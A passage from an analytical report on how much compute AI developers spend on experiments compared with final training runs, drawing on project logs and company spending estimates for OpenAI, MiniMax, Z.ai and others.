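Failed jobs took only 0.3% of GPU time on SAKURAONE, but that figure isn't comparable with Moshi's 10%. It is based on how jobs ended, while López-Rauhut and colleagues looked at whether the resulting model was any good. Cancelled jobs took more GPU time on SAKURAONE than any other kind, and users may have cancelled some of them because the runs were going badly.

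A developer who wants to save compute should therefore concentrate on large runs. If Kyutai had avoided every failed run and all debugging, K would have fallen only from 26 to about 23, whereas halving the compute for design and tuning would have reduced it to 17. López-Rauhut and colleagues recommend taking special care with runs of more than a GPU-month and monitoring them closely. They also suggest doing most ablations with smaller models or fewer training steps. If Kyutai's ablations and safety analyses had used a tenth as much compute, K would have fallen by 2.6, as much as from eliminating every failed run. Cutting back on debugging could increase total compute, because a small test can prevent a large run from failing.

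### SmolLM3, a conventional text model

SmolLM3 shows how much less experimentation a familiar design can require. Hugging Face, a company that hosts and develops open AI models, trained this 3-billion-parameter text model on about 11 trillion tokens. Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025) breaks down the compute for pretraining:

| Work | GPU-hours | Added to K |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Main pretraining run | 276,480 | 1.00 |
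| Pretraining ablations | 69,120 | 0.25 |
| Mid-training ablations | 46,080 | 0.17 |
| Restart and debugging | 46,080 | 0.17 |
| Total | 437,760 | 1.58 |

K is therefore about 1.6, though the inputs are somewhat uncertain. The table assumes 15 days of pretraining ablations, but the accompanying text gives 20, which would raise K to 1.7. The main run's 30 days include downtime, whereas Hugging Face's *SmolLM3* (2025), the post that announced the model, gives 24 days of training. If the other six days count as development, K is 2.0, or 2.1 with the longer ablations.

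None of these figures includes post-training experiments. The supervised fine-tuning run covered only about 8 billion tokens, less than 0.1% as many as pretraining, so including the final post-training runs would barely change the denominator. The experiments behind those runs could affect the ratio more. SmolLM3's 1.6 is most comparable to the 4.9 for Olmo 3's pretraining and mid-training combined.

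Hugging Face ran more than 100 ablations for SmolLM3, but they averaged less than 1,200 GPU-hours each, or about 0.4% of the main run. Some used the full 3-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens, less than 1% of its final training data. Others used a 1-billion-parameter model on 45 billion tokens, which took eight GPUs about a day and a half. These short runs were useful because the team was making limited changes to a recipe that already worked. It had trained a 1.7-billion-parameter predecessor, SmolLM2, and knew which English, mathematics and code datasets were good.

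The team also needed SmolLM2 to find a bug that the ablations had missed. After about 1 trillion tokens, the new model was doing worse than SmolLM2 had at the same point, even though it was larger and had better data. The engineers found that the software that split the model between two GPUs had used the same random seed for both halves, so their starting values were correlated. Fixing the bug and restarting training added 0.17 to K, but if nobody had noticed until the end of the run, repeating it would have added 1.0. A team without an earlier model to compare against might well have taken longer to notice, since the training error was still falling.

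Helium was also a conventional text model, yet its K was 6.5. Much of the gap with SmolLM3 comes from the length of the final runs, since Helium's took about 71,000 GPU-hours, a quarter of SmolLM3's. Kyutai also used more compute on development, about 386,000 GPU-hours compared with 161,000 for SmolLM3 before post-training. If Helium's final run had been as long as SmolLM3's and its development compute had stayed the same, K would have been 2.4.

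### Why Moshi's final share was so low

López-Rauhut and colleagues give three reasons why Moshi's final share was so far below those of BLOOM and the OLMo models. First, Kyutai built Moshi from scratch soon after the lab was founded, so its logs include exploratory work that an established lab might have done for earlier projects. Kyutai (2024) announced that a team of eight had produced the first prototype in six months. Second, speech-to-speech models were new. Developers of text models can use scaling laws to learn from small experiments, but Kyutai had to do more of its testing at large scale. Third, the study counts experimentation, debugging and other work that earlier studies often left out.

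The third reason can explain only part of the difference. Early experimentation took 25% of the compute, ablations and safety analyses 11%, failed runs 10% and debugging 3.9%. Removing all four would leave at least half of the total, and more if some runs belong to more than one group. K would then be at least 13, still well above the figures for BLOOM and the OLMo models.

Comparing the modules supports the second reason. The same lab built all of them, so its age and general experience can't explain why K was 6.5 for Helium and about 40 for the main model. If every module had had Helium's K, K for the whole project would have been 6.5 instead of 26. But some of that gap comes from the other modules' short final runs, so novelty probably accounts for only part of it.

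The Helium figures are also less certain, because López-Rauhut and colleagues couldn't check individual runs. The final-run total looks right, since training a 7-billion-parameter model on 2.1 trillion tokens takes about 8.8 × 10²² FLOP, and doing this in 71,000 H100-hours implies a utilisation of about 35%, which is typical for a large run. There is no similar check on the development total. If it omits small tests or abandoned runs, Helium's K should be higher and the gap between the two models smaller. The comparison between the main model and the data generator doesn't have this problem, because both sets of figures come from the run logs.

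The first reason combines two effects, and the logs aren't enough to test it. A complete record raises the measured K, and a new team may use more compute because it has more to learn. Both could have contributed to Helium's K of 6.5. To separate them, researchers would need equally complete logs from a later, similar Kyutai model, including any earlier experiments the team reused.

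## Company spending: OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai

The companies that train the largest models keep their records private, unlike Ai2 and Kyutai, which opened theirs to researchers. Epoch AI has estimated the company ratio for OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai without access to their private records, pricing the final runs at what it would have cost to rent the hardware.

| | OpenAI | MiniMax | Z.ai |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
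| Spending period | 2024 | October 2024 to September 2025 | July 2024 to June 2025 |
| Models released | April 2024 to March 2025 | 2025 | October 2024 to September 2025 |
| R&D compute | $5 billion | $141 million | $216 million |
| Final runs | $480 million | $32 million | $27 million |
| Final share | 9.6% | 22.6% | 12.3% |
| K | 10.4 | 4.4 | 8.1 |

(The amounts for final runs are the published shares multiplied by the spending.)

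### OpenAI's $5 billion

In September 2024, OpenAI gave investors financial documents that journalists later saw. Epoch AI took three figures for 2024 from the resulting press reports: $3 billion for training compute, $1.8 billion for inference (running finished models for users) and $1 billion for research compute "amortized" over multiple years.

Epoch AI counts both amounts as R&D compute. The final runs of everything OpenAI released in the period probably cost about a sixth of the $3 billion in "training" spending, so most of that money must have gone to other runs. Treating the full $3 billion as the cost of the final runs would give a K of 1.7, which is too low.

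The $1 billion for research is harder to interpret. Amortising a cost means spreading it over several years in the accounts, so a company that spends $2 billion and amortises it over two years records $1 billion in each. Epoch AI assumed a two-year schedule and doubled the figure, which brings R&D compute to $5 billion. Companies usually do this with equipment they own, and OpenAI rented nearly all of its compute, so it isn't obvious what it was amortising. Other readings give different ratios:

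| Reading of the $1 billion | Research spending in 2024 | R&D compute | Final share | K |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI spent $1 billion | $1 billion | $4 billion | 12.0% | 8.3 |
| Two-year schedule, partly for 2023 spending | $1.5 billion | $4.5 billion | 10.7% | 9.4 |
| Two-year schedule, all for 2024 spending (Epoch AI) | $2 billion | $5 billion | 9.6% | 10.4 |
| Four-year schedule, all for 2024 spending | $4 billion | $7 billion | 6.9% | 14.6 |

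The second row assumes that research spending tripled between 2023 and 2024. In that case, the $1 billion recorded for 2024 would include half of each year's spending. Without any doubling, the final runs' share is 12%. Under every interpretation, the final runs account for less than an eighth of the total.

The documents also predate the end of the year, so they include projections for the last quarter. Epoch AI checked their figures against OpenAI's 2024 revenue of about $3.7 billion and its widely reported losses, which together are consistent with compute spending of $6 billion or more. This supports the total but can't show how OpenAI divided the money between research and training.

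### Pricing the released models

GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, was by far the most expensive of the models. Epoch AI had better evidence about the cluster than about the number of operations, so it estimated the cost by multiplying the number of GPUs by the length of the run and an hourly price. It estimated that the cluster had 40,000 to 100,000 H100s, based partly on satellite images of a Microsoft site in Goodyear, Arizona. The run probably began in May 2024 and ended in September, so Epoch AI used a length of 90 to 165 days. It used a price of $1.50 to $3.00 per GPU-hour. Each range runs from the 10th to the 90th percentile.

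Taking the middle of each range on a logarithmic scale gives

63,000 GPUs × 122 days × 24 hours × $2.12 ≈ $390 million

If the three quantities vary independently, the cost has an 80% chance of being between about $205 million and $750 million. GPT-4.5 alone would account for 4% to 15% of the $5 billion.

For the other models, Epoch AI estimated FLOP and converted them to money. The costs below are a reconstruction from its ranges, assuming a utilisation of one third and the same hourly price:

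| Model | Epoch AI's range | Cost at the midpoint |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.5 | See above | $390 million |
| GPT-4o | 1–5 × 10²⁵ FLOP | $40 million |
| Sora Turbo (video) | 10²⁴–10²⁶ FLOP | $18 million |
| GPT-4o mini | 10²⁴–10²⁵ FLOP | $6 million |
| Updates of GPT-4o, such as image generation | 1–100% of GPT-4o's compute | $4 million |
| o1, o3 and other reasoning models | 1–30% of their base models' compute | $3 million |

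These add up to about $460 million, close to the $480 million implied by the published share. GPT-4.5 accounts for roughly 85% of the sum, so OpenAI's K depends mostly on Epoch AI's guesses about the size and duration of that one run. If the run cost twice Epoch AI's estimate, K would be 5.7 instead of 10.4.

K also depends on when GPT-4.5 was released. If OpenAI had delayed it until April 2025, it would have fallen outside the window, and the remaining final runs would have cost less than $100 million. K would then have been over 50, even with the same total spending.

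### MiniMax and Z.ai

MiniMax and Z.ai are Chinese developers that listed on the Hong Kong Stock Exchange in January 2026. Their listing documents give R&D compute directly, so Denain and Wu didn't need to interpret leaked figures. Most of the final-run costs came from estimates of FLOP, using this formula:

cost = FLOP / (peak FLOP per second × utilisation × 3,600) × price per GPU-hour

The 3,600 converts seconds to hours. Denain and Wu assumed H800 processors, which have a peak speed of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second in the usual 16-bit format. At 23% utilisation, the middle of their range for pretraining, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP takes about 1.2 million GPU-hours and costs $2.6 million at $2.12 an hour. The cost falls to $1.2 million at 35% utilisation and $1.50 an hour, and rises to $5.6 million at 15% utilisation and $3.00 an hour.

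To combine these uncertainties, they ran a simulation of 50,000 draws. In each draw, they sampled one utilisation and one price for all the models, and a FLOP count for each model that lacked a firm figure, then calculated the total. The models shared a utilisation and price because a company that gets a good rental price for one run probably gets it for the others. Errors in these two values therefore don't cancel out across models, which makes the range wider than separate draws would.

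R&D spending is the amount the company actually paid, but the cost of the final runs is estimated from an assumed market price. An error in that price therefore changes the final runs' estimated share of spending. If MiniMax paid $3.00 an hour rather than the assumed $2.12, the true share is about 1.4 times the published one.

Reinforcement learning adds another uncertainty. Denain and Wu give its utilisation as 5–20% in their main text and 1–10% in the appendix. The middle of the appendix range is about a third of the middle of the main-text range, so using it would roughly triple the cost of that stage. This makes little difference for a model trained only briefly with reinforcement learning, but it could matter a great deal for later models.

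The figure in Z.ai's listing documents covers fees to outside computing services but not hardware the company owns, so its real R&D compute was somewhat higher. The share used for final training runs was therefore somewhat lower, unless Z.ai also used its own hardware for those runs.

### Matching spending to releases

Denain and Wu allow one quarter between spending and release. That adjustment is small for a company with steady spending, but Z.ai's spending was rising steeply. In a separate breakdown of company costs, Epoch AI puts Z.ai's R&D compute at $183 million for the first half of 2025, which leaves only $33 million of the $216 million for the second half of 2024.

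With a delay of two quarters, the same models would correspond to spending from April 2024 to March 2025. That spending comes to between $125 million and $141 million if Z.ai spent evenly within each half-year, and no more in the spring of 2024 than in the summer. The final share would be about 20% and K about 5, compared with 12.3% and 8.1. The delay alone could account for most of the difference between Z.ai and MiniMax.

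Epoch AI's breakdown gives $142 million for MiniMax's R&D compute in the first three quarters of 2025, but Denain and Wu give $141 million for those three quarters plus the last quarter of 2024. Both figures can be right only if MiniMax spent almost nothing in that extra quarter. If the $142 million is correct for nine months and MiniMax spent at the same rate in late 2024, the total for the four quarters was $189 million, the final share was 17%, and K was 5.9. The correction is probably no larger than this, because MiniMax was growing and so probably spent less in late 2024.

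### How far MiniMax's figure depends on Hailuo 02

The largest uncertainty for MiniMax is the training cost of Hailuo 02, a video model. The company didn't publish enough information to calculate the model's training compute, so Denain and Wu estimated a cost of $5 million to $51 million (90% interval), with a median of $18 million. They thought this reasonable because the Hailuo models brought in 32.7% of MiniMax's revenue in 2025, and companies tend to spend more on training commercially important products. However, revenue is only a rough indicator of what a single training run cost.

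Without the Hailuo family, the median final share falls from 22.6% to 12.2%, or about $17 million. Adding different costs for Hailuo 02 to that amount gives:

| Cost of Hailuo 02's final run | Cost of all final runs | Final share | K |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $5 million | $22 million | 16% | 6.3 |
| $18 million | $35 million | 25% | 4.0 |
| $51 million | $68 million | 48% | 2.1 |

(The middle row differs from the published 22.6% because the medians of skewed distributions don't add up exactly.)

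The 12.2% figure understates the share for MiniMax's other models, because Denain and Wu removed Hailuo's final runs but left its experiments in the R&D total. If Hailuo's experiments and final runs together took 32.7% of R&D compute, in line with its share of revenue, the other models' share would be 18% and their K about 5.5. A K between 5.5 and 8.2 is therefore a better estimate for MiniMax's language models than the headline 4.4, though it still covers any other products the company was developing.

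### What else the spending pays for

None of these ratios describes a single language model, because the R&D spending also covers basic research, other products and early work on future models.

Spending on future models probably explains much of the gap between company and project ratios. If a third of OpenAI's development compute in 2024 went to models released after March 2025, excluding that third would lower K from 10.4 to 7.3. A full correction would also add earlier spending on the models in the window, but while spending is growing quickly, that amount is smaller than the amount removed.

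Morrison and colleagues treat the company estimates as support for their own measurement, since the 82.2% development share for Olmo 3 falls within the companies' range of 77–90%. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because the figures cover different things. The Olmo 3 figure excludes synthetic data and counts only GPU-hours for work on one family of models. The company figures include synthetic data, everything else the researchers did, and rented machines that stood idle. The shares could therefore match by chance, and a change in OpenAI's release schedule would have been enough to make them differ.

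### Why lower utilisation narrows the gap

Experiments usually achieve lower utilisation than final runs. Denain and Wu expect this to make development look smaller in FLOP than in dollars, while Morrison and colleagues expect it to make the gap "even larger".

Denain and Wu are right that K must fall when dollars are converted to FLOP, because less efficient experiments perform fewer operations for the same money. If experiments are half as efficient as the final training run, K falls from 10.4 to 5.7 for OpenAI, from 4.4 to 2.7 for MiniMax and from 8.1 to 4.6 for Z.ai. Morrison and colleagues' conclusion would hold for a conversion from FLOP to dollars, and they may have swapped the two directions.

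Applying the corrections for utilisation and future models lowers OpenAI's K to about 4.1. Both are guesses, but neither is extreme, and together they remove most of the difference between OpenAI's ratio and those measured for ordinary text models.

### When only the final run has a price

The best-known example is DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024. DeepSeek's technical report gives the training cost as $5.576 million, based on 2.788 million H800 GPU-hours at an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU-hour. The figure covers pretraining, extension to longer documents and post-training but, according to the report, excludes earlier research and ablations on architectures, algorithms and data.

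This is about a seventh of the roughly $40 million that GPT-4o's final run cost. That comparison is fairer than one with OpenAI's $5 billion, which would suggest that DeepSeek worked about 900 times more cheaply. If DeepSeek-V3 had the same K as Olmo 3, its total compute would have cost $31 million at the same hourly price. DeepSeek hasn't published the figures needed to check this estimate.

The DeepSeek hours also provide a check on Denain and Wu's formula. DeepSeek-V3 uses 37 billion parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which takes about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The model trained largely in an 8-bit format, for which Denain and Wu use a higher peak speed of 1.513 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. With that speed and 23% utilisation, the formula predicts 2.63 million GPU-hours of pretraining, close to the 2.664 million DeepSeek reported. This suggests that the assumed utilisation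 is realistic for a Chinese developer using these chips, though one match doesn't prove the method.

GPT-5 shows that a project can cost more even when its final training run is smaller. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes the smaller run to a change in method. Until late 2024, developers typically used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. New ways of training reasoning models then made extra post-training so useful that a developer could reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pretraining. In Epoch AI's illustration, a model that once needed $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training would now need only $20 million of pretraining and the same $2 million of post-training.

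If development costs $1 billion in both cases, making the final run nine times cheaper reduces the total by only 15% and raises K from 6 to 46. Someone who estimated the total by multiplying the cost of the final run by a fixed K would wrongly conclude that the total had also become nine times cheaper.

Development may well have come to need more compute too. Scaling up the new post-training methods takes a lot of testing, which requires more time and compute on a larger model. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI made GPT-5 as large a project as it could before competition forced a release. If so, the experiments limited the size of the final run.

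GPT-5 likely took more total compute than GPT-4.5, because OpenAI's R&D compute budget grew from $5 billion to a projected $9 billion. This isn't certain, because nobody outside OpenAI knows how much of either budget went to each model. If each budget represents the period when its model was developed, GPT-5 took more compute as long as its share of the $9 billion was more than 56% of GPT-4.5's share of the $5 billion.

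### Spending in 2025 and 2026

Later figures separate R&D from inference, which is a different split from the one K requires:

| Company and period | All compute | R&D compute | R&D share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI, 2024 | $6.8 billion | $5.0 billion | 74% |
| OpenAI, 2025 | $16.3 billion | About $8 billion | About half |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $6.8 billion | $4.1 billion | 60% |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | $8.9 billion | More than $4.5 billion | More than half |

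The totals for OpenAI come from Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). The $6.8 billion for 2024 is the sum of the $5 billion and $1.8 billion above, so it presumably includes the doubled research cost and can't be used to confirm it. For 2025, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) splits spending roughly evenly between R&D and inference. That implies about $8 billion for R&D, a little below the earlier projection of $9 billion. The R&D share has fallen because inference has grown quickly, and K could have risen or fallen over the same period.

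*OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO* (Stan, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI spent about $19 billion on research and development in 2025. This figure uses the accounting definition of R&D, which includes costs such as researchers' pay. Using it in place of R&D compute would more than double the ratio.

Anthropic published its prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), on October 26, 2026. Compute and infrastructure cost the company $8.945 billion in the first half of 2026, up from $2.334 billion a year earlier, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). Downing (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, reports that most of this went to R&D and less than a third to serving customers. R&D includes both experiments and final runs, so this split doesn't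 show what share went to final runs. To match OpenAI's 2024 share, Anthropic would have needed to spend about $390 million of its 2025 R&D compute budget on final runs.

Timing is a bigger problem for estimating that share than it was for Epoch AI's OpenAI estimate. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Anthropic's compute cost $5.6 billion in the second quarter, which leaves about $3.3 billion for the first. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* gives nearly $10 billion for the third. Spending from April to September was therefore about 1.7 times spending from January to June. If R&D kept a constant share, moving the window one quarter later would raise K by the same factor.

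OpenAI filed its own listing papers confidentially in June 2026, according to CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a newsletter post about Anthropic's filing, puts the expected listing in 2027. SpaceX, which now develops AI models as well as rockets, listed in June 2026. It rents some of its computing capacity to other companies, including Anthropic and Google, so an analyst using its accounts would have to separate that capacity from what SpaceX uses for its own research before calculating a ratio.

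Research compute is also becoming harder to distinguish from inference compute. Epoch AI found that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, had recently been doubling about every month. When an agent writes or runs an experiment, the chips are performing inference for development work. A company that records this compute as inference will report less R&D compute, and a lower K, than one that records it as research.

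## Experienced labs and first-time groups

Cottier thought a top developer might manage with a K of about 2, while amateurs building a large language model for the first time might need about 10. If he was right, forecasts of when a model will be copied need to account for who is copying it. Cottier built a simple model of how skill and compute trade off, and records from several projects now provide relevant evidence.

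### Cottier's model of talent and compute

Cottier wanted to know how much training a group could afford on a given budget. In his model,

Q = B × U / (K × D × P)

Q is the compute of the final run in FLOP, B is the total compute budget and U is utilisation. P is the price per FLOP of renting chips on demand, assuming they run at peak speed, and D is the fraction of that price the group pays. Cottier used a D of 0.63 for a group that rents for a year at a discount and assumed 0.3 for one that owns its hardware.

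An experienced team should have a higher U and a lower K. Cottier also expected a lower D, because the best teams tend to work for companies with their own data centres. He combined the three into a "talent factor", U / (K × D).

GPT-3's final run took 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP. At 2022 prices, an A100 cost about $2.90 an hour, or $0.0026 per 10¹⁵ FLOP at peak speed, so a run with perfect utilisation and no discount would have cost about $820,000. Cottier worked out what a group would need to replicate GPT-3 on three budgets. The last two columns follow from his figures:

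| Budget | Talent factor needed | U | K | D | Final run | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $1 million | 0.82 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.3 | $0.49 million | $0.98 million |
| $3 million | 0.27 | 0.4 | 4 | 0.35 | $0.71 million | $2.9 million |
| $10 million | 0.08 | 0.3 | 5 | 0.63 | $1.7 million | $8.6 million |

He thought only the leading labs could do it for $1 million, since a K of 2 means knowing almost exactly how to train the model before starting. A well-funded start-up might do it for $3 million with four engineers who had each spent at least a year training models with billions of parameters. Four people with two years of such experience between them might succeed with $10 million, if somebody else paid for the compute. In his summary, he more cautiously estimated $2 million for the leading labs, with a 90% interval of $0.5 million to $5 million.

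The total rises almost ninefold from the first row to the last. K accounts for a factor of 2.5, the price discount for 2.1 and utilisation for 1.7. The discount depends little on skill, because a beginner with a generous sponsor could get it too. EleutherAI paid nothing for the compute behind GPT-NeoX-20B.

The $10 million case also assumes a group with some experience. If K were 10, with the same utilisation and discount, replicating GPT-3 would cost $17 million, and $10 million would pay for a final run only 58% as large as GPT-3's.

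Cottier acknowledged that utilisation doesn't seem to rise linearly with experience, and that the model leaves out project length and the difficulty of setting up the organisation. He was 70% confident in the model's broad implications, allowing for the budgets and talent requirements to be off by a factor of two either way. A more basic limitation is that K is an input, so the model shows what follows if inexperience raises K but provides no evidence that it does.

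An estimate can also easily count a beginner's failures twice. In a separate estimate of the cost of GPT-3's final run, Cottier compared a group that owned its hardware, reached 50% utilisation and had no interruptions with one that rented, reached 20% and lost half its compute to restarts. The first would pay $0.5 million and the second $8.1 million, a sixteenfold difference before any allowance for experiments. Under the definitions used here, the compute lost to restarts is development compute. The $8.1 million already includes it, so multiplying that figure by a beginner's K would count it again.

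### Why experience can raise or lower K

Inexperienced teams presumably have more failed runs, but failed runs alone are unlikely to raise K from 2 to 10, which would require losing as much compute as eight final runs use. In López-Rauhut and colleagues' records of Moshi, failed runs used only 10% of the compute. Beginners may lose more compute to runs that finish normally but teach them little, such as tests at the wrong size, than to failed runs. They would log those runs as tuning.

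Published recipes let a team skip some of this work. Zhang and colleagues largely followed GPT-3's settings for OPT-175B, partly to reduce the risk of unstable training. They still had to test their own data, and dropped parts of the Pile, a public text collection, after these made training less stable in 1.3-billion-parameter models.

Following a recipe didn't prevent problems in the large run. Among the smaller OPT models, the learning rate fell as size increased, from 0.0006 for the smallest to 0.00008 for the 66-billion-parameter model, but the largest model started at 0.00012. When its training diverged, the engineers lowered the rate. A lower starting rate might have helped, but nobody tested this.

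Open code like Megatron-LM, by contrast, saves engineering time and raises utilisation, so it can make a whole project cheaper without changing K much. Megatron-LM, Nvidia's software for dividing a large model among many GPUs, helped the developers of OPT-175B, GPT-NeoX-20B and BLOOM. Sid Black, who did most of the work on GPT-NeoX-20B, told Cottier that Megatron-LM was frustrating to extend but "really fast".

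An experienced lab also builds on work from its earlier projects, and the new project's K excludes the compute used for that work. Suppose a lab uses 4 units of compute on experiments for one model and 1 unit for the next, and each final run takes 1 unit. K is 5 for the first model, 2 for the second and 3.5 for the two together. The lab saves compute on the second model because of the experiments it ran for the first, which a newcomer who budgets for a K of 2 has overlooked.

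Experienced labs at the frontier can have a high K because, although their staff are skilled, they also test untried ideas, many of which fail. However, Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) points out that a shortage of compute pushes smaller labs towards risky ideas that could save a lot of it, while a frontier lab may prefer a proven recipe because a failed run would cost it much more.

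### Learning from a stronger model

A follower can also learn from the pioneer's finished model. In distillation, as developers loosely use the term, a stronger model writes many answers and the follower trains its own model on them. DeepSeek did this with its reasoning model R1, using the answers to train smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family. The results, which Epoch AI collected, depend heavily on the test and the size of the model:

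| Model | MATH (mathematics) | GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Distilled, 32 billion parameters | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Distilled, 7 billion parameters | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled, 1.5 billion parameters | 83.9% | 33.8% |

Epoch AI estimates that reaching the same scores without distillation would take several times as much pretraining compute for GPQA and orders of magnitude more for MATH. It thinks distillation could plausibly reduce the compute needed several-fold across a broad range of abilities, though the evidence is weak. Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks with a sixth of the training tokens, but distillation was only one part of its recipe, so it accounts for at most that sixfold saving in tokens.

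The extra training can take very little compute. About 4 billion tokens are enough to distil R1. Training a 32-billion-parameter model on that many takes about 8 × 10²⁰ FLOP by the usual formula, or roughly 1/4,000 of the compute for pretraining DeepSeek-V3, R1's base model. The follower still needs a capable base model to start from.

Distillation can lower total compute while raising K, because it can shrink the final run proportionally more than the experiments. Suppose a project would have needed 20 units for experiments and 10 for the final run, giving a K of 3. If distillation cuts the experiments to 10 units and the final run to 2, the total falls from 30 units to 12, but K doubles to 6. These figures exclude the compute the pioneer used for the stronger model. The follower may also pay for that model's answers as a customer, and the bill might not be counted as research compute.

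A follower can learn only so much this way. Distilled models tend to do better on the benchmarks their developers targeted than on other tasks, and a frontier company can keep its best model private. Strong reasoning across many kinds of task usually also requires large-scale reinforcement learning. That stage had a K above 11 in Olmo 3, so distillation may help least with a stage that needs many experiments relative to its final run.

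### Comparing the claim with project records

If experience were the main influence on K, beginners' projects would have the highest values. The records don't follow that pattern:

| Project | Developers' experience | K | Other influences |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Noor | Early large model, built with a partner | 1.3 | Planned final runs |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | Small team with several earlier models | 1.5 | Little compute for testing |
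| BLOOM | New workshop with some experienced members | About 3 | Shared expertise, one cluster counted |
| Helium | Experienced researchers at a new lab | 6.5 | Short final run |
| Moshi, whole project | The same lab | 26 | New kind of model |
| Models up to OLMo 2 | Established institute | 1.5–1.7 | Several generations counted together |
| Olmo 3 | The same institute, with more experience | 5.6 | More stages and a larger budget |

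GPT-NeoX-20B was Cottier's real example for the $10 million case, but its K was 1.5 rather than 5, and its utilisation was about 38%. Even if the team had paid the one-year rental price, its talent factor would have been 0.40, which is better than he required of the start-up in the $3 million case.

Stella Biderman gave Cottier other reasons besides luck. The team had already trained several models with 1 to 4 billion parameters, besides GPT-J, and had talked at length with researchers at DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. It also had too little compute to use as much for testing as for training, and Biderman thought it had probably tested less than it should have. A low K can therefore reflect a shortage of compute, because K measures only the experiments a team ran, which may be fewer than it needed.

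EleutherAI originally set out to replicate GPT-3, but its 20-billion-parameter model fell well short of that. A group that uses up its compute before it can start a final run has no K. Records of finished models therefore leave out the beginners who did worst, which makes the extra compute due to inexperience look smaller than it is.

Noor comes closer to a first attempt. The Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi and the French company LightOn set out to train four Arabic language models, the largest with 13 billion parameters, when the best existing Arabic model had 1.5 billion. *A Holistic Assessment of the Carbon Footprint of Noor* (Lakim, Almazrouei and colleagues, 2022) puts research and development at 16,800 A100-hours and the four main runs at about 60,100, for a K of 1.3. Dividing the total by the largest model's run alone gives 2.3.

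The experiments used models with 100 million to 1.5 billion parameters, trained on 10 to 30 billion tokens. At the speed Lakim and colleagues report, the largest experiment would take about 750 GPU-hours, so the whole research budget would cover only 22 experiments of that size.

Noor's K is probably too low, because the project was still under way. Lakim and colleagues calculated the main runs from model size and an assumed speed, so their figure leaves out crashes and repeated training. If the largest run had failed halfway and started again, K would have risen from 1.3 to almost 1.6. They also expected research compute to grow roughly with model size, since problems such as numerical instability take more compute to fix in a large model. The partners weren't complete beginners, as they had already worked with another large-scale AI service.

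BigScience, the workshop behind BLOOM, was a new organisation too, but Biderman was among its contributors. One of its engineers told Cottier that probably just three people had handled the engineering and production work. A newcomer with a few such specialists may be in much the same position as an established lab. BLOOM's K was 2.7 when measured by emissions. López-Rauhut and colleagues cite a final share of 31%, which would make K 3.2. Both figures are closer to Cottier's estimate for a top developer than to his estimate for amateurs.

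Kyutai's logs for Moshi contain the best evidence that knowledge lowers K. Post-training had a K of about 110 for the main speech model but only 9 for the data generator, a close variant that the same team trained afterwards. Kyutai's staff were experienced, so Moshi doesn't show what happens when beginners build a model.

At Ai2, K rose as the team gained experience. Morrison and colleagues attribute the increase to added stages, where experience in pretraining may help only a little. But K also rose for pretraining, where experience should have helped most. The team had a larger budget, and may have run more experiments because it knew which ones were worth trying.

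None of these projects was both a true first attempt and fully documented. Kyutai's logs are the most complete, but its researchers had worked on such models before. The Noor figures come from less experienced developers but stop before the main runs were finished. Cottier's estimate of 10 for amateurs therefore remains untested. Testing it would require logs from an experienced group and an inexperienced one that trained similar models with similar access to compute.

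### Do followers experiment less?

Denain and Wu looked for the effect of learning from others in company spending. A company behind the frontier can learn from papers, rumours and its rivals' models, or from knowing that something is possible. It should then need fewer experiments and put a larger share of its R&D compute into final runs.

MiniMax fits this prediction, with a final share of 22.6% compared with OpenAI's 9.6%. Z.ai doesn't clearly fit, because its 12.3% is close to OpenAI's figure. Denain and Wu's 90% interval for MiniMax's share is 6.4% to 23.5% when they exclude the final runs of its Hailuo video models, and that range includes both OpenAI's and Z.ai's shares.

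Denain and Wu found some support in Anthropic's accusation that MiniMax had extracted more than 13 million exchanges from its Claude models, more than DeepSeek or another Chinese developer, Moonshot. They give no date for the extraction, so it may have come too late to affect the models they counted. The evidence for Z.ai is weaker, because although its GLM-5 model often calls itself Claude, it could have learned that from AI-written text on the web. They conclude that estimates for three companies, with such wide error bars, can't settle the question.

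Even with better data, the final runs' share of total compute might be the wrong thing to compare. A company could have a low share because it experimented a great deal, or because it relied heavily on distillation and so had small final runs. Comparing the total compute used to develop models of similar ability would test more directly whether followers save compute.

Epoch AI similarly argues that companies with around a tenth of the frontier's compute benefit from ideas that spread from the leaders, but still have to work out which ones succeed in practice. In 2025, Anthropic alone spent more than ten times as much on compute as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai together. Both Chinese companies still spent much more on experiments than on final runs. Even a follower that understood every innovation in a rival's model on the day of its release might need three months to train its own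 version, and the rival would have moved on by then. Leading companies also copy from smaller ones, especially when the smaller ones publish their models. Epoch AI thinks distillation could make a tenfold gap several times smaller but probably not close it.

The spending figures show that borrowing ideas doesn't eliminate the cost of experiments. They can't show how much the two companies would have spent without those ideas, and some of the experiments were presumably attempts to improve on others' work. Keeping up with the frontier is also harder than copying one particular model, because that model doesn't improve while the follower copies it.

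### Forecasting replication

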